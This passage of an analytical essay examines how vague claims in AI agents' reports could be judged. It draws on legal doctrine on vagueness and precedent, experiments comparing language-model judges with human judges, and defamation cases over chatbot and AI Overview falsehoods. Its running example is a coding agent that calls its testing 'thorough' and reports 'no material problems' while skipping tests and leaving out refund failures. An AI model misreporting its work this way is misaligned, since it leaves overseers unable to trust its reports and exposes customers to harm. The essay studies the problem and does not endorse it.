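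Somebody still has to set the goal. Software can estimate how many deaths and how many lost hours would follow from a limit of 52, but lawmakers have to decide how many hours they would give up to save a life. The payment company would likewise have to decide how much trouble for customers it will accept to release a week earlier. If the company leaves this open, the model judge will settle it when it decides a case, and the company may not notice that the model has made policy.

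### Learning a standard from past decisions

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, also begins with the difficulty of stating goals. He imagines an AI agent that manages a client's retirement savings. When its designers tell it to maximize her expected wealth, it takes enormous risks, because a small chance of a fortune raises the average. They then tell it to maximize the probability that she has at least enough to live comfortably. It makes her rich on paper, but with assets that nobody could sell in quantity without collapsing their price.

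Nay compares three kinds of language for instructing such an agent. Programming languages are consistent but literal, and plain language is flexible but unpredictable. He thinks legal language balances consistency and flexibility better, so he would tell the agent to act as the client's fiduciary, the legal term for someone who must put another person's interests first. Courts have applied that duty in so many situations that the word conveys more than a long list of instructions could. Programming has ambiguities too. In an experiment Nay describes, 52 programmers separately wrote code to enforce simple speed limits, and their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets for the same driving data.

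Nay turned US court opinions into thousands of test items to find out whether models understood fiduciary duty. A model from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 got 27 percent right, which was worse than guessing. OpenAI's latest model in January 2023 got 78 percent, and the release before it got 73 percent. Nay predicted that understanding of legal standards would improve as models did, and today's models are far more capable than any he tested.

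A model that has absorbed thousands of decisions about a word may be able to apply it to the next case without a hearing, but judges had to decide those earlier cases first. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay describes law as resting on verifiable resolutions, which come ultimately from a court opinion or, short of that, from legal experts. His proposal therefore reduces the need for new rulings but doesn't explain how a word would get its legal meaning if no one had ever ruled on it. Securities law has half a century of decisions on "material," but a model interpreting "material problems" in a test log would have to rely on general usage and whatever the company's engineers wrote in old bug reports.

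### Formulas for "reasonable"

Automation can also change what a standard means. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, examines the test for negligence in American law, which compares someone's conduct with what a reasonably prudent person would have done. Sheppard argues that this test may be easier to code than is conventionally thought, because scholars have proposed several competing readings of it and some are close to formulas. People who want to automate the test will be tempted to adopt the formula-like readings, even if few lawyers accept them.

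One reading compares the defendant's conduct with average conduct. Another, named after the judge Learned Hand, treats someone as careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Both readings would fit the agent's claim to have tested the payment service "thoroughly", but they can give opposite verdicts. Suppose agents on similar jobs usually run 85 percent of their tests. This agent ran 90 percent, so by the average it was thorough. Now suppose that the forty missing tests would have cost $4 to run and had a 1 percent chance of revealing a fault that would cost customers $5,000. The expected loss is $50, well above $4, so under Hand's formula the agent should have run them.

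Sheppard expected better technology to make the mainstream readings easier to automate, including one that looks to a community's shared conventions. Language models have largely proved him right, since a model judge can read "thoroughly" in its ordinary sense without a formula. He also objected that jurors take part in governing when they apply the test, and that replacing them with a machine ends this however well the machine performs. A company's release review never had a jury, so the company gives up less by using a model than a public court would.

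### The payment report before a model judge

Suppose the company gives the model judge the test from *TSC* and asks whether "no material problems" was true. A capable model would very likely call the four refund failures material, as the panel did. It could also read the forty skipped tests at once. If twelve of them cover card payments, it would probably reject "thoroughly" as well.

The agent could also ask the model judge before it writes the report. It would then receive a specific instruction to run the twelve card-payment tests and list the refund failures, instead of a general duty to be thorough and mention what is material. This is a micro-directive in Casey and Niblett's sense, and it answers the complaint that an agent learns what its words meant only after it has used them. But an agent and a judge running on the same model may overlook the same problem.

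The proposal works only if the model judge's verdicts are good. It is easier to show that they are consistent, and most experiments on AI judges measure consistency much better than correctness.

### A sympathetic defendant

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave federal judges a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the portrayal. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character.

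*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found the opposite pattern. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. The 31 judges in the original experiment had responded to sympathy, but law students had behaved much like GPT-4o. The model followed precedent in over 90 percent of cases and the students in 85 percent, according to Tech.co's *Study*. The model was what legal theorists call a formalist, a judge who applies only the law as written.

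In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran tried to make the model less formalist by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it outright to consider sympathy. Sometimes it acknowledged the sympathetic facts, but it then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran think this counts against the model, because few people believe students judge better than experienced judges. In *Cyber-U*, Norton and Rapoport quote their argument that judges' willingness to depart from rules is a strength, since it lets them avoid morally or socially bad outcomes. But Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, says that if the law compels her to create a bad precedent, she will hold her nose and do it.

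The formalist has an advantage in a release review, because the company gains nothing if the verdict on failed refunds depends on how likable the sales manager is. The experiment therefore offers some support for using a model where the company already has a precedent to apply, but it doesn't show how well a model decides when no precedent applies.

### Kansas or Nebraska

In a second experiment, judges had to apply either a rule or a standard. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed an invented case about a car accident. Some judges sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming, which follows a rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. Others sat in South Dakota, which uses a standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship"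 to the dispute. The experiment also varied which state was the scene of the accident and which was the parties' shared home, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. About eight judges decided each of the eight resulting versions.

Klerman and Spamann (2024) report that judges followed the law about 77 percent of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard. Because the numbers were small, they consider this weak evidence at best that rules constrain judges more. Sympathy had no detectable effect this time. Judges applying the standard still tended to choose the law of the place of the accident (Spamann and Klerman 2023).

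Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 followed the law in every case, under both the rule and the standard, and so did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The judges reportedly did so 52 percent of the time. In a lecture that April, Posner described the models' decisions as completely consistent and free of mistakes, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

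The comparison is fair for the Wyoming cases. The rule there depends on one fact, so a judge who picks the wrong state has made a mistake, and a model that never makes that mistake is better at this task. In the South Dakota cases, the researchers had to decide which answer counted as following the law. They could reasonably expect the parties' shared home to prevail, but the place of an accident is also a connection to the dispute, and judges must weigh such connections under the standard. Posner and Saran concede that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion it gives.

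Suppose a case is so close that half of all competent judges would choose Kansas and half Nebraska. If the researchers mark Kansas as correct, a model that always answers "Kansas" scores 100 percent and the judges score 50, although none of them has misunderstood anything. The judges in the actual experiment may have made real errors, since many seem to have fallen back on an older, more familiar rule. But the data can't distinguish a judge who never applied the standard from one who applied it and gave great weight to the scene of the accident.

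The score of 100 percent under the standard therefore shows that GPT-5 consistently gives the conventional answer. That is useful for a word like "material" in the many cases where engineers agree. The score is weaker evidence about the four refund failures, which sensible engineers disagree about.

### Law and justice

Many standards require a judge to weigh competing considerations. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested how models do this when a legal rule conflicts with a just outcome. Their six experiments, which used short written cases and produced about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

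People balanced law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. Prompts to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made the models somewhat less rigid. Posner and Saran had no success with similar prompts, so the effect may depend on the model or the case.

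The finding about precedents is a problem for anyone who wants a model judge to follow a growing body of rulings. It seems to conflict with the war-crimes appeal, where precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o. Perhaps a precedent matters when it supplies the law on the disputed point but adds little when the instructions already favor one side. How models respond when a system retrieves similar past cases for them is a separate question.

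*Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) describes a related study by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim that included a newer model. They gave models the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and comparable dilemmas. They sometimes added instructions to decide by the consequences, by moral duty or by a balance of the two. GPT-4 decided by consequences and essentially ignored the instruction to follow duty. OpenAI's o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance the two approaches when told to. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, came closest to the human respondents.

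That last result suggests the rigidity may not be permanent. All three models Katz and Zamir tested date from 2024 or 2025, so the findings may not describe current models. Judging the payment report also requires a different kind of weighing. Under *Basic*, the probability and size of the harm are part of the legal test, whereas Katz and Zamir's models had to balance the law against something outside it.

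### Recovering a hidden contract term

The best evidence that models can be right comes from contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman took real signed contracts and hid a term that the parties had negotiated, usually one that set out what would happen if a certain event occurred. They gave readers the rest of the contract and a scenario that would trigger the missing term, and asked what the term was. They could then check the answers against the signed contract.

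Laypeople recovered the term about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Law students did barely better, experienced lawyers recovered it 59 percent of the time, and the models 88 percent. Different models with different prompts consistently gave the same answers. The models also did well on more than a hundred other contracts of various types.

Arbel and Hoffman also tested how much the models relied on the text. When they rewrote contracts to favor the other side, the predictions changed accordingly, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and one-third from the contract's wording. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal. It dropped to about 60 percent when the term was unusual, which was still better than any group of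 people.

This is evidence of accuracy, and it supports using a model where a company or its contracts imply an answer that nobody wrote down. If a company's engineers have labeled thousands of past bugs as blocking a release or not, a researcher could hide some of the labels and test whether a model recovers them. If it does, the company has good reason to let it label routine failures. The results on unusual terms suggest that the model would make mistakes where a company's standards are unusual. For example, if a payment company treats a one-cent rounding error as an emergency, the model might still label the error as an ordinary company would.

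Recovering a hidden term differs from deciding a borderline case, because the parties had agreed on the term and so there was a fact to find. The engineers may never have agreed on anything that would settle whether the four refund failures are "material", and no document records the answer. Arbel and Hoffman chose their task because critics had argued that legal meaning has no accessible "ground truth", or known correct answer, to check a model against. Their experiment refutes this for terms that the parties had agreed on. They argue that the models would probably do as well on many terms the parties might have written but didn't, except where the parties deliberately disagreed. This is plausible for ordinary omissions, but people often choose a vague word like "material" because they could not agree on a precise one.

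### Models that agree with one another

When there is no known answer, researchers often compare model judges with people or with each other. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar examination. Each had the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's answer. On some essays, the examiners split two to one over how to apply the regulation.

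On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, three leading models from 2026 (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) scored 0.77 and the examiners scored 0.36. But on the disputed essays, 22 of the 26 models graded in or near the range of the two examiners in the majority, and none reproduced the minority's reading.

For vague words, this matters more than the agreement score, because disagreement among careful people is usually the first sign of a borderline case. A panel of models would have hidden the disagreement over the Thai regulation. If three models all classified the refund failures as "material", the company could not conclude that its engineers would agree, because the models may share a reading of the word that nobody chose.

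*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reached a similar result with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three model judges and three people rated legal reasoning that models had produced under three set-ups, and all six ranked the set-ups in the same order. The paper concludes, however, that "reliability is not validity". On how comprehensive the reasoning was, the agreement score was 0.41 among the models and only 0.09 among the people, yet each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33).

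*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, is more favorable to the models. It used the average of the judges' sentences as its benchmark, since nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did, and the study takes this as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately. But suppose four judges impose 2, 4, 6 and 12 years for the same crime. Their average is 6 years, and they deviate from it by 3 years on average. A program that answers "7 years" in every case deviates by only 1 year, without using any facts about the crime. The average is a sensible benchmark if the judges' differences are random error, but a poor one if the judge who imposed 12 years noticed something important.

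A model can also be highly consistent and still disagree almost completely with another model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models made a total of 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity arises and the other party would receive full compensation. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time.

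Whoever chooses the model therefore chooses part of the standard. Experiments by He and colleagues support this, since five models often disagreed about the same principles. Arbel and Hoffman suggest "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties to a contract name the model in advance. The payment company and the supplier of its coding agent could do the same. Neither side could then look for a favorable model after the failures, though they would first have to agree on which model's interpretation of "material" to use.

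### How much freedom to give the judge

Consistency also depends on the procedure a model judge follows. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) takes its comparison from military wargames, where referees have had to choose between rules and standards for two centuries. In the 1820s, players of the Prussian Kriegsspiel resolved moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires used judgment instead because the tables were too slow for real operations. Current handbooks describe both methods.

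Epstein used 378 actions from nine games in which scripted players responded to a fictionalized AI security incident. Each player stated the odds that an action would succeed, an adjudicator turned the odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die roll decided the result. Epstein kept every roll the same and changed only how the adjudicator set the target. Under the rigid method, a rulebook set the target. Under the semi-rigid method, a model could adjust the rulebook's number, and under the free method, the model chose the number itself. A fourth method used a panel of four model judges. The models were Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both recent systems.

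When Epstein ran the same judge again on the same 378 actions, 3 to 6 percent of outcomes changed under the semi-rigid method and 14 to 16 percent under the free one. Replacing Opus with Gemini changed about 3 percentage points more outcomes than a repeat run did, but nine games are too few to confirm a difference that small. For these two models, the judge's freedom affected stability more than the choice of model did. In the contract experiment, by contrast, changing the model could reverse the answer.

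The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the total number of successes moved by only 8, so 24 outcomes must have changed in one direction and 16 in the other. A company that looked only at the share of reports its judge approves could miss most of these changes, although each one matters to the agent or customer affected. Epstein also recorded how widely the panel's members differed on each ruling, hoping that this would identify the fragile rulings, but it did not.

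A judge that starts from a number in a rulebook will naturally vary less, and Epstein says he measured the stability of rulings, not whether they were right. He also hasn't yet shown that the results carry over to grading AI systems' work. Still, the results suggest a practical design for the payment service. The company could give the model judge the kind of provisional thresholds a panel might use, and let it depart from them only for stated reasons. This gives up some of the promise of Casey and Niblett's scheme, because people have to write the thresholds.

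### When the facts run out

Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that no improvement in models would be enough, because judgment cannot be reduced to computation when the values behind a norm are contested and changing (Legal Theory Blog, *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026). One of their examples is imprecision, where settled facts don't determine which side of the line a case falls on. The refund failures fit this description.

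The argument is convincing about prediction, because a model can't find an answer that nothing yet determines. Human judges can't find it either, but they still have to decide. The argument doesn't explain why a person should make that decision, but Posner offers a reason. In a close call, he said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". He also doubts that the reasons a model gives are the ones behind its decision. That worry applies to people too, since the judges in the war-crimes experiment wrote about precedent while their decisions varied with the defendant's character.

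Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects even to a model that accurately predicts what a good human judge would decide. He argues that its predictions would come from correlations between patterns in legal texts. A company can reasonably care less about this than a court would. If a model reliably predicts which failures the company's engineers would consider material, the company can use those predictions however the model produced them.

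But such a prediction needs a human decision to predict. Benchmarks need human judgments too. *JusticeAxis* (2026), for example, scores models' legal judgments against three references that lawyers wrote. If the company stops asking people, it can no longer tell whether the model's use of "material" still matches theirs, and future models may learn the word from earlier models' verdicts. The company could let the model judge decide routine reports and have engineers independently decide a random sample of them. The sample should include reports on which several models agree, because in the Thai study most models gave nearly the same reading of essays that divided the examiners.

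## Whether reasoning about vague legal duties carries over to vague statements

Rudy Stanko was driving at 85 miles per hour, and the vague words were in the law he had to obey. In the payment case, the company's norm that agents must report truthfully is clear enough, and the vague words are in the report. All four approaches to judging the report borrow legal arguments about cases like Stanko's, in which officials apply a vague duty to a known act. Those arguments may not work as well when the vague words come from whoever is being judged.

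### A vague word that the speaker chose

A vague statement is fairly easy to turn into a vague duty. An agent that must report truthfully may write "I tested the service thoroughly" only if it did so. This duty contains the word "thoroughly", which an adjudicator can apply to the 360 tests much as a court applies "reasonable" to a speed. So far the analogy holds, and the arguments about cost, error and evasion carry over.

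But a legislature chooses its words once, for everybody, while an agent chooses new ones in every report. Montana's drivers had the same phrase to interpret for 43 years. An agent may write "thoroughly" on Monday and "rigorously" on Tuesday, and a definition of the first word doesn't obviously apply to the second. This is a problem for anyone trying to define vague words in advance and for a panel trying to build up precedents. It is less of a problem for a model judge, which can interpret any phrase it is given, or for a company that refuses vague reports, which can refuse both words. The company can also do something courts can't do with ordinary speakers, which is to give its agents a fixed vocabulary where "thoroughly" is the only word allowed for praising their own testing.

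### What a reader would take the words to mean

When courts judge statements in defamation and misrepresentation cases, they ask what a reasonable person would have understood and compare that with the facts. They don't usually look for the exact boundary of a word. What a reasonable person would have understood is itself an open standard, so the reasoning about standards also applies to words that no legislature wrote. The US Supreme Court used a reasonable-investor standard in its cases on the meaning of "material" and on statements of opinion.

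Tribunals have begun to do the same with AI systems. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that someone who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

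In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which is related to fraud but requires carelessness rather than a deliberate lie. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a statement that was "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading", and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said and that the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason for customers to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$812.02, which included $650.88 for the extra fare, plus interest and fees.

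The chatbot's statement was precise enough that anyone could show it was false by comparing it with the written policy. Hedley (2024), in a mailing-list post titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, so it may not influence other courts much. The case still resembles the payment dispute more closely than the defamation cases do, because the person who lost money was the reader who believed the statement.

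A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT falsely said that Mark Walters, an American radio host, was "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters sued over the statement, which he hadn't read himself. This statement too was precise, and Riehl established within about an hour and a half that it was false.

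Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) describes the Georgia test as whether the words could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts" about the plaintiff. The judge applied it to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce false information before and had received repeated warnings that it makes mistakes. According to AEI, a think tank, he had also received a message from ChatGPT that it could not open the link to the complaint. The judge concluded that such a reader would not have taken the output as fact, and ruled for OpenAI. She also found no evidence that the company had been careless or malicious, and Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

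In September 2026, a federal court in Illinois assumed a different kind of reader. Jimmy Keene, who once went undercover in prison for the FBI, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was "serving a life sentence without parole". One version added that he had murdered three women. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), the judge reasoned that an ordinary person who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants facts and has no reason to doubt the answer. A link to an accurate Wikipedia page did not make up for the falsehood. Google relied on *Walters*, but the judge distinguished that case because Riehl had deliberately used a chatbot and had seen many signs that its answer was wrong.

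The judge let Keene's suit continue over three of the four summaries, without yet deciding whether readers had seen a disclaimer. The suit did not continue over the fourth, which said that he "was convicted of drug trafficking". The fourth summary comes closest to a dispute over wording, because Keene had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs and the authorities later expunged the conviction.

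The difference between the two readings would matter a good deal in a release review. Suppose the manager has seen the agent write "thoroughly" ten times, six of them after poor testing. A reasonable reader in his position, as in *Walters*, would no longer take the word as fact, so the agent's bad record would protect it. But an ordinary reader, as in *Keene*, would still take it as fact, and the claim could be false. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. A company that adopts the reader's test has to specify the reader, and if it wants its agents' words to stay informative, it should probably choose one who takes them at face value.

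### "Dubious business practices"

A Munich court has dealt with vaguer words. In January 2026 somebody searched Google for a publisher's name and the German word for a fraud scheme. The AI Overview described the publisher as "known for dubious business practices" (as translated in TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*). Its text also included specific allegations, such as that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and demanded payment from people who had already paid.

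"Dubious" has borderline cases, just as "thoroughly" does. German law also separates facts from opinions. The same court's *Abgrenzung von Meinungsäußerung und Tatsachenbehauptung* (2026), a February ruling unrelated to AI, classed a statement as factual because it could be tested against evidence. "Dubious" on its own might not be testable in that way. But according to the headnotes of LG München I (2026), the ruling against Google, a search company is liable for AI summaries that contain either untrue factual claims or impermissible opinions about a business. Security Management reports that the court also held that AI statements lack the free-speech protection a person's opinions may have, because an algorithm produces them.

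*Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that the court found nobody had accused these publishers of misconduct and that the AI Overview had confused them with other companies. The vague sentence was therefore unfounded no matter how bad a practice must be to count as "dubious", so the court didn't have to settle that threshold.

The Munich judges had in mind a reader even less careful than Keene's. In German media law this is a *Titelseitenleser* (roughly, "front-page reader"), who reads the headline but not the article. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* explains that labeling the text as AI-generated was not enough for such a reader. In May 2026 the court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims and allows fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google said it would appeal.

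A vague claim also appears among the 22 statements in a Delaware suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. Most are precise, such as the claim that he shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. But Google's AI also described him as an "unacceptable level of risk to children" because of a "confirmed criminal record". Evidence can't establish what level of risk is acceptable, but it can show whether he has the record. If he doesn't, a court could find the statement misleading because its basis is false. The Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in July 2026. Google did not argue that any of the statements was true. The court would not decide what disclaimers users saw, or whether a reasonable reader could have believed the statements, until after the exchange of evidence.

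A September 2025 case in Frankfurt came closer to a dispute about meaning. Plastic surgeons had objected to an AI Overview about medical procedures, and the court found that it was not false when read in its full context, PPC Land reports. The court refused an injunction but accepted that Google could be liable for a summary that was objectively wrong. It used a reader's understanding of the whole text to decide whether the text was true, not just whether somebody would believe it.

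None of these decisions seems to have depended on exactly where a vague word stops applying. This may be because of which disputes reach court, more than any limit on what courts can do. A lawyer who can sue over an invented murder conviction has little reason to sue over "dubious", and American defamation law usually requires a provable falsehood. The payment report can't be judged by pointing to an invented fact, because the agent tested the right service and its log is accurate. An adjudicator could fault "no material problems" for leaving out the refund failures, but deciding whether 360 tests out of 400 were "thorough" means deciding where that word stops applying. The new decisions on AI systems supply no precedent for that.

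### Who has to guess

Stanko could demand fair notice because he did not write Montana's speed law. The agent, however, chose the word "thoroughly" itself and had the exact figures in its log. The manager who reads the report has to guess what the word means. Customers waiting for refunds are also at risk, though they will never see the report.

A speaker who picks a doubtful word when a clear one was available can fairly bear the risk of an unfavorable reading. The tribunals in British Columbia and Munich took a similar view when they refused to make readers check a company's statements for it. This reasoning weakens the case for refusing to judge vague reports, since it leaves arbitrary enforcement as the only ground. It also weakens the main complaint against an adjudicating panel, which is that its rulings come after the conduct. Supporters of precise rules can use the same reasoning,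 since a published definition gives readers notice.

Once a verdict carries a penalty, speakers again have a claim to advance notice of what is required of them. In Munich, Google objected that the publishers' requests for an injunction were too vague. The court disagreed, and its order lists the forbidden claims one by one. With €250,000 at stake each time, a general order against "misleading summaries" would have left Google guessing about every new summary. The Georgia judge had a related worry about Walters's argument that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. She answered that this would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been. The agent's supplier has little to complain about if the payment company merely marks a report as false, but if the company withholds $50,000, the supplier can reasonably ask where anyone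 had written down what "thoroughly" required.

### Asking for the statement again

A court has to judge someone's driving as it happened, but a company that receives a vague report can ask for a better one before it releases anything. Legal doctrine on vagueness offers little guidance on such requests because it is based on the assumption that the act is already over. The option to ask for a restatement most strengthens the case for refusal and, to a lesser extent, the case for a verifier.

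The court cases give some reason for caution, because asking an AI system again can make its statement more specific without making it truer. ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not open the complaint, but it supplied a summary when he kept asking for one. Keene alleges that searches for his net worth returned one summary that mentioned a life sentence for "multiple convictions" and another that mentioned a life sentence for three murders. In Munich, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning on February 2 and resubmitted the complaint through Google's online form, but a search on February 10 still returned much the same claims.

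According to the complaint in the Starbuck case, Google's AI admitted that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 unique users, and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe these admissions while claiming that the system habitually fabricates. The judge let both allegations stand, but only because a Delaware plaintiff at this stage needs to show what is possible, not what is probable. The AI's statement cannot confirm the number of users, however precise it is, though Google's records might.

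These systems answered from training data or web pages, and some date from 2023. A current coding agent with a complete test log should do much better. Still, the company should accept a restatement only if it can check that restatement against a record the agent could not alter. It also needs to ask for the restatement before anyone acts on the original statement. Moffatt booked the first flight on the day the grandmother died, and a person reading a search summary has no reviewer who could send it back for clearer wording.

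### A verdict that may bind nobody

Courts must pick a winner even when the evidence is nearly balanced, so they have rules for deciding under uncertainty. Moffatt had to prove the claim "more likely than not", and when Air Canada produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 each way. The outcome of a lawsuit can also depend little on the truth. For example, Walters lost even though the statement about him was false.

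A reviewer who only wants to know whether the payment report is true doesn't have to decide for one side. She can answer that "thoroughly" is a borderline description of this test run, or that six readers in ten would accept it. This helps people who want to use a model as the judge, because an opinion that binds nobody needs less authority behind it and is easy to revise. It also helps those who would refuse to judge, since "neither true nor false" becomes an acceptable answer. But it weakens the case for a body that follows precedent. Courts follow past decisions partly because it is unfair to treat similar parties differently, and that reason doesn't apply to an opinion with no consequences.

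Many verdicts will have consequences. The manager either releases the software or holds it back, and a contract may make the supplier's payment depend on whether the report was true. The parties then need a more definite answer than "borderline", from someone whose authority they have accepted. The company might use quick, nonbinding opinions for most reports and go to a panel only when money or a release depends on a disputed word.

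### Which parts of the legal model transfer

The reader's test transfers with the least change. The Delaware court called AI defamation "a new frontier" but decided the motion with established case law, and the other tribunals also relied mostly on doctrines older than chatbots. The practice of drawing conclusions against a party that holds the evidence and doesn't produce it also transfers, and may work even better with agents because they can easily attach a full log. Kaplow's comparison of costs still applies, but anyone who writes definitions has to include the effort of covering every vague word an agent might use, or of restricting its vocabulary.

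Those who favor refusing to judge vague statements can't argue that judging them is unfair to the speaker, because the speaker chose the vague word. They have to show instead that restating the claim takes little effort and that the company can check the result. If they also want to excuse vague praise as opinion, they need a reason other than the speaker's freedom of expression, which the Munich court denied to an algorithm's output.

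Supporters of an adjudicating body can explain why a panel should judge a report by how its reader would understand it, and why ruling after the fact is usually fair to the writer. But they still have to show that a ruling on whether one test run was "thorough" would help anyone predict the ruling on the next. Court decisions about AI systems don't show this, because so far they have mainly concerned invented crimes and misstated policies, which would be false under any reading.

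## Whether precedent makes a vague term more predictable

A ruling that one test run was "thorough" can guide the next agent only if it limits what a later panel may decide. Some legal theorists think this limit comes from a rule the first court laid down. The philosopher John Horty thinks it comes from the reasons the court ranked above others, and his account is precise enough to show how much a single ruling settles.

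### Ranking one reason above another

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out Horty's "reason model". It describes a dispute by its factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favor one side. A decided case has the form

*c* = ⟨*X*, *R*, *s*⟩

Here *X* is the set of factors present, *s* is the side that won, and *R* is the reason the court gave, a set of factors in *X* that favor *s*. The decision ranks *R* above any reason the losing side could have drawn from *X*. In symbols, *U* < *V* whenever *U* contains only the loser's factors from *X* and *V* is a reason for the winner that contains all of *R*.

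A later court may decide for either side, as long as it doesn't reverse a ranking of reasons that an earlier decision established. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty therefore describes courts as gradually building a shared order of priority among reasons, rather than writing and amending rules.

In an invented precedent, an earlier release of the payment service charged the customer twice in about one card payment in 20,000. The agent listed this failure in an appendix, which few readers reach, and still concluded that it had found "no material problems". The failure was rare and the agent had disclosed it, which favored the agent. But the failure also affected real payments and recurred whenever the same conditions did, which counted against the agent. The panel ruled the failure material solely because it affected real payments. This ruling ranks "affects real payments"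 above "rare" and "disclosed", both separately and together.

The precedent requires a panel to call the four disputed refund failures material, even if its members would have preferred another answer. The failures affect real payments, and the agent's best excuse is that few customers use the currency. Accepting this excuse would reverse the earlier ranking by putting rarity above the effect on payments.

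In a third dispute, a double charge happened once and nobody could reproduce it. The agent disclosed it in an appendix, and a nightly program already reverses such charges before they reach the customer's statement. The first panel never weighed "affects real payments" against "a fix is already in place". The new panel can therefore distinguish the precedent and rule the failure immaterial because of the fix, or follow the precedent and rule it material. Both rulings are consistent with the model, which doesn't determine which one the panel should choose.

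Recurrence, rarity, disclosure and a fix can each be present or absent in a failure that affects real payments, so there are 16 combinations. The first ruling settles the eight without a fix. If the panel in the third dispute excuses the failure because of the fix, its ruling settles four more, those with a fix and no recurrence. The four in which the failure keeps recurring despite a fix remain open.

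The result is much weaker if people keep finding new factors. Suppose an agent persuades the panel that it also matters whether customers can get their money back by phoning the help desk. There are now 32 combinations, and the same two rulings settle only 16, which is half instead of three quarters. Precedent can make "material" predictable quickly if a few familiar features decide most disputes. It helps less if each dispute depends on a new feature, as with the residual clause in *Johnson*, which four Supreme Court decisions failed to settle.

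### Narrowing a ruling afterwards

The count also assumes that later panels accept the first panel's reason as written. A panel that disliked the first ruling could point out that the double charge recurred, and claim that the ruling depended on recurrence as well as the effect on payments. The precedent would then cover only recurring failures and settle four combinations instead of eight.

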